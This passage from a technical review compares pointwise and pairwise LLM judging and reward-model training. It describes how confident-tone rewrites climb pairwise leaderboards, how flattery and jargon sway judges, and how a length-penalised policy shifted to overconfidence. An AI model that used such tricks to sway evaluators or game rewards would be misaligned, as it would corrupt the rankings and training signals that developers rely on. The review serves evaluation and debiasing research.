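Jeong and colleagues tested both formats on two sets of ordinary answers and one adversarial set. The ordinary sets are 1,131 human judgments of MT-Bench answers, with ties allowed, and 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with no ties among the human labels. The adversarial set is LLMBar-Adversarial. Each cell gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, with pointwise scoring first and pairwise judging second.

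| Judge | MT-Bench, plain scores | RewardBench chat, weighted scores | LLMBar-Adversarial, weighted scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 / 60.7 | 75.7 / 88.0 | 52.4 / 36.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 / 67.9 | 88.6 / 95.8 | 82.8 / 77.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7 / 67.2 | 91.9 / 96.1 | 78.1 / 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 / 69.4 | 90.2 / 93.9 | 87.8 / 85.9 |

Pairwise judging was more accurate on ordinary pairs, except with Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench, where pointwise scoring was more accurate. Pointwise scoring was also more accurate on adversarial pairs for all four judges.

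GPT-4o's large gap on MT-Bench is probably due in large part to coarse scores. The scores there were plain numbers, and two answers with the same score counted as a tie. With weighted scores on the RewardBench pairs, GPT-4o's gap was under four points, but the datasets differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weighting. Pairwise judging still led with all four judges on those pairs, so coarse scores can't explain its whole advantage on ordinary answers.

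The adversarial results are an equally serious problem for the view that scores merely hide biases. GPT-3.5 chose the wrong answer far more often when it saw both answers together than when it scored each one alone. Those scores were weighted too, and the human labels had no ties, so the two formats would have been about equally accurate if they had followed the same underlying estimates, as in the example with 6.1 and 6.3. Comparing answers seems to change how much a fault counts, at least for weaker judges.

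The explanations that accompanied wrong verdicts support this. Jeong and colleagues read 100 of them and found that 64 correctly described the chosen answer's flaw. The figure is approximate because they did the reading themselves and focused on the weaknesses of the worse answer. A written explanation also may not reflect what produced the verdict. Still, a finer scale would not fix errors in which the judge correctly describes an answer's flaw and chooses that answer anyway.

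Their remedy is PREPAIR, the hybrid in which a judge analyses each answer alone before comparing them. One test prompt asked for an example of artificial intelligence. The first answer listed many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the second described a robotic vacuum cleaner. When GPT-3.5 was given both answers together and explained its reasoning, it praised the first for its breadth and chose it. Under PREPAIR, it analysed the first answer separately, noted that the prompt had asked for only one example, and chose the second.

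On the adversarial pairs, PREPAIR raised GPT-3.5's pairwise accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2%, slightly above its pointwise accuracy. GPT-4 improved from 77.7% to 80.9% but remained below its pointwise accuracy. On MT-Bench, PREPAIR kept GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o within a percentage point of their ordinary pairwise results and lowered the results of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by about three points each. All four models still did better with PREPAIR than with pointwise scoring.

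PREPAIR calls the judge three times for each pair, instead of once for a single comparison, although the separate analyses can be reused when an answer appears in several pairs. The extra calls make the most sense for a weaker judge that may face answers written to sway its verdict.

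## What follows for leaderboards and reward models

Leaderboards give developers a reason to train models to write answers that sway a judge. Many leaderboards rank models by having a judge compare their answers in pairs, so a model that learned to sound confident might rise without getting any better. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a model could rise this way.

### Climbing a leaderboard by sounding confident

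The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B judge the six models' MT-Bench answers. Each judge compared the answers in pairs and also scored them separately. The researchers converted the scores into wins, losses and ties to compute an Elo ranking for each format. They then had a language model rewrite the answers of the three lowest-ranked models (GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) in an assertive tone, and computed the rankings again. The three models climbed sharply under pairwise judging but moved less under pointwise scoring.

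However, Tripathi and colleagues name GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 as the low-ranked models in the pointwise ranking. If those are the bottom three of six, Alpaca-13B ranked above GPT-4, which was clearly the strongest of the six when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench. GPT-4 may be listed by mistake. If the list is correct, the pointwise ranking was stable but badly wrong, so its stability is no reason to trust it. The researchers would also have rewritten different models' answers for each ranking, so the two sets of movements would not be directly comparable.

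Ties may also have made the pointwise ratings look steadier. Elo predicts a model's average result against a rival from the difference D between their ratings, usually with a tie counting as half a win:

expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

If a confident rewrite raises a model's share of wins against a rival from 40% to 60%, with no ties, the model goes from about 70 rating points behind to about 70 ahead, a gain of about 141. If 80% of the comparisons are ties and the rewrite has the same effect on the rest, the average result, counting a tie as half a win, rises only from 0.48 to 0.52, and the gain shrinks to 28 points. Change in rank is a fairer measure of the rewrite's effect than change in points, because ties also shrink the gaps between the other models.

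The pairwise result doesn't depend on any of this. Rewriting alone moved weak models up, although better prose may explain part of the rise, as it may in the flip test.

### Reliable rankings can still be biased

A useful leaderboard should also give much the same ranking when the judge changes. Anand studied this with 350,000 judgments. In the pointwise part, nine judges used a 0-to-5 scale to score 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). The questions came from three public benchmarks and a set Anand had selected to separate strong systems from weak ones.

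Averaging over more questions removes the luck of which questions came up. It can't remove a judge's particular liking for one system. Anand's single-judge ceiling is the reliability that one judge would reach with unlimited questions:

ceiling = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ)

Here σ²ₛ is the variance between systems that the judges agree on, and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance from their disagreements about particular systems. A ceiling of 1 would mean no such disagreement, and 0.8 is a conventional threshold for acceptable reliability. The pointwise ceilings depended heavily on the questions and on which judges Anand included.

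| Questions | All nine judges | Six current judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Anand's selected questions | 0.746 | 0.929 |

The ceiling for pairwise judging was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, with the answers shown in both orders. The sample was small, with complete data for only 11 systems and 19 questions. Some systems were much weaker than others, which makes agreement easier. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974, depending on the order.

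Anand compares these figures with a pointwise range of 0.600 to 0.798 and concludes that the gap is larger than the uncertainty. That range leaves out the three higher ceilings for current judges. Pairwise judging is still ahead of all of them, but its lead over the best pointwise results is small and could be due to chance. Better scoring instructions also raise the pointwise ceiling. When Anand replaced a generic scoring prompt with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling on the same questions rose from 0.623 to 0.798.

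Pairwise judging introduces position bias. Being shown first gave systems an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points, but the advantage varied widely and reached 25 points for one system. A leaderboard that always showed the newcomer first would therefore help some newcomers much more than others. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, less than the average bias. Even when each pair is judged in both orders, Anand estimates that one judge needs a difference of about 10 points to separate two systems reliably on benchmarks of 500 to 805 questions. Of the 53 improvements, 37 were below the threshold for their benchmark size. The 17 published pointwise improvements on MT-Bench that Anand recovered were also all too small to detect.

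None of these reliability figures can reveal a bias that all the judges share. Suppose quality differences between systems contribute a variance of 0.06 and disagreements between judges contribute 0.01. The ceiling is 0.06 / 0.07 = 0.86. Then suppose every judge favors a confident tone equally, and that tone varies independently of quality and adds a variance of 0.03. Because the judges agree about tone, this variance counts as a difference between systems, and the ceiling rises to 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90 even though the ranking is less accurate.

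This makes Anand's result compatible with the flip rates that Tripathi and colleagues found, because judges with the same weakness will agree with one another.

### Three choices in training a reward model

Tripathi and colleagues also warn that pairwise judging produces misleading training signals. They trained no reward model, so they are inferring this from their results with judges. The inference is plausible, but the 35% flip rate doesn't carry over to training data, because the flip test always adds the distractor to the losing answer, whereas in ordinary data good answers can sound confident too. A reward model will learn to favour confidence only if the labels favour it overall, or if confidence correlates with something else the labels favour.

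"Pairwise" can also refer to three different things in reward modelling. One is how people or judges label the answers, by scoring each one or by choosing between two. Another is the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. If R(x, a) is the model's reward for answer a to prompt x, a pointwise loss penalises its distance from a label s:

(R(x, a) − s)²

The most common pairwise loss, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, uses the preferred answer a⁺ and the rejected answer a⁻:

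−log σ(R(x, a⁺) − R(x, a⁻))

The function σ turns the difference in rewards into a probability, so the loss is small when the preferred answer gets a much higher reward. The remaining choice is whether the finished model scores one answer or compares two. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats this choice as separate from the choice of loss, and developers do combine the two in different ways.

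| Type of reward model | Labels | Training loss | In use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model for human feedback | Preferences | Pairwise | Scores one answer |
| Regression model | Scores | Pointwise | Scores one answer |
| Model trained on score differences | Scores | Pairwise | Scores one answer |
| Comparing model | Preferences | Predicts the text of the verdict | Compares two answers |

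Reward models are usually trained on pairwise labels with a pairwise loss, but they score responses pointwise. The experiments of Tripathi and colleagues apply most directly to the labels, when a language model supplies them.

### What a pairwise loss cancels

A pairwise loss does remove one kind of irrelevant influence. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, write the reward as f(x, a) + b(x). The first term depends on the answer, and the second shifts every answer to a prompt by the same amount, as when a judge gives low scores to all answers to a hard question. To see what happens to a distractor, add a term for it:

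r(x, a) = f(x, a) + b(x) + c · d(x, a)

Here d is the amount of the distractor in the answer, such as how confident it sounds, and c is how strongly the labels favour it. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt gives

r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂) = f(x, a₁) − f(x, a₂) + c · [d(x, a₁) − d(x, a₂)].

The prompt term b cancels, but the distractor cancels only if both answers contain the same amount of it. Suppose a confident answer has f = 1.0 and d = 1, a plain answer has f = 1.3 and d = 0, and c = 0.5. The confident answer's score minus the plain answer's is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the worse answer wins, however hard the prompt was.

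Cancelling b can still be useful. Lee, Kim and colleagues compare a model that learns each reward with one that learns the differences between rewards for the same prompt. If the model can't represent b, learning each reward may distort its estimate of f. They construct a case in which this distortion leads to worse choices, while learning differences finds the best answer.

For linear models, neither method is always better. In the simulations, learning each reward did better when b was zero and answers of different quality rarely appeared under the same prompt, because few pairs then carried any information. Learning reward differences did better as b grew.

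They also ran a test on language model answers, using numerical labels from three existing reward models. They trained simple linear scorers on 800 prompts and measured regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best answer. With at least 64 labelled answers per prompt, scorers that learned differences had clearly lower regret on all three sets of labels. With 512, the reduction was 9.7% to 24.0%. Many preference datasets have far fewer answers per prompt. The labelling models also supplied the rewards for the test, so any distractor that raised their scores would have counted as quality.

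### Ratings and preferences in practice

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) made the closest comparison of the two kinds of training on matched data in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Their annotators rated two answers to each prompt on a five-point scale, then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B on this data and tested them on RewardBench. The best regression model scored 93.0. A standard pairwise loss gave 91.5, and a version that gave more weight to strong preferences gave 92.7. Training on the ratings first and then on the weighted preferences raised the score to 93.7. Models that compared two answers directly scored 90.0 or below.

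The preferences contained information that the ratings missed. Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating. This supports the argument about score resolution, although the evidence comes from people rather than models. However, the annotators saw both answers while rating them, so the study can't show whether rating answers in isolation protects against distractors. Another limitation is that RewardBench measures general accuracy, and only some of its pairs are designed to mislead.

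Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and preferences independently. The two disagreed in 58% of 42,000 comparisons by GPT-3.5 and in 59% of 500 by people. In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in only 8.9% of GPT-3.5's comparisons and 14.2% of people's.

The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its preferences, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small model, Alpaca-7B. They measured how often the chosen answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged in pairs, the preference-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated each answer separately, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. Each reward model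 beat the other under the kind of evaluation that matched its training, though only slightly under ratings. The same pattern appeared when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs before training, which suggests that the labels, and not only the loss, were responsible.

### Single-answer reward models have distractors too

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models can be distracted by irrelevant features even when they score one answer at a time. It tested four such models for a preference for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add one of these features, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions in the final pair had therefore been rewritten by the model, a control that the flip test lacks.

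The reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. They preferred flattery about as often as people did, but three language models used as pairwise judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. This fits the view that pairwise judging is more easily swayed, but the judges and reward models differed in much more than judging format.

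The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of the human-labelled pairs used to train the reward models, annotators chose the answer with list formatting in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer had it, and the jargon-heavy answer in 54.4% of pairs where only one was jargon-heavy. A reward model can learn such a tendency and exaggerate it.

To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues added counterfactual training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the label. These examples lower c in the equation above, because the answer with more of the distractor always loses. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from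 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favoured those last two features more than people did, so the new examples overcorrected.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against a reward model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, so a test of length bias alone would have shown a success, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty was responsible.

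### Choosing a format for each use

For a leaderboard of general answer quality, pairwise judging is the better starting point, with each pair shown in both orders and to more than one judge. The leaderboard's operators should also check how easily style can change a model's rank. They could have one model rewrite a weak model's answers in two tones, confident and neutral, and submit both versions. If the confident version ranks higher, the leaderboard is rewarding tone. Small differences in win rate shouldn't decide a model's place.

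Pointwise scoring is safer for narrow criteria, such as following formatting rules, preferably with probability-weighted scores and a check that scores fall when an answer breaks a rule. If a program can check the rules directly, that is better still. Landesberg's results favour direct comparison for choosing between two ordinary answers. If someone may have written an answer to sway the judge, PREPAIR, the hybrid method of Jeong and colleagues, is a better choice.

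Filtering training data by a minimum standard requires scores with a fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues recommend regression models for this, because rewards learned from preferences are only meaningful relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. Their best preference-trained model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, so no obvious cut-off separates good answers from bad. They suggest using models that compare answers when a person makes the final decision and can use a written explanation.

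For reinforcement learning, a model that scores one answer at a time is fast and, in tests, was more accurate than one that compares two. Developers who can afford it should collect both ratings and preferences, and record how strong each preference is. A pairwise loss is most promising when there are many labelled answers per prompt or when scores vary between prompts for irrelevant reasons. Neither loss removes a distractor that the labels favour, so the training data needs examples in which the answer with the distractor is labelled as worse. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward on answers from models optimised against it, and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.
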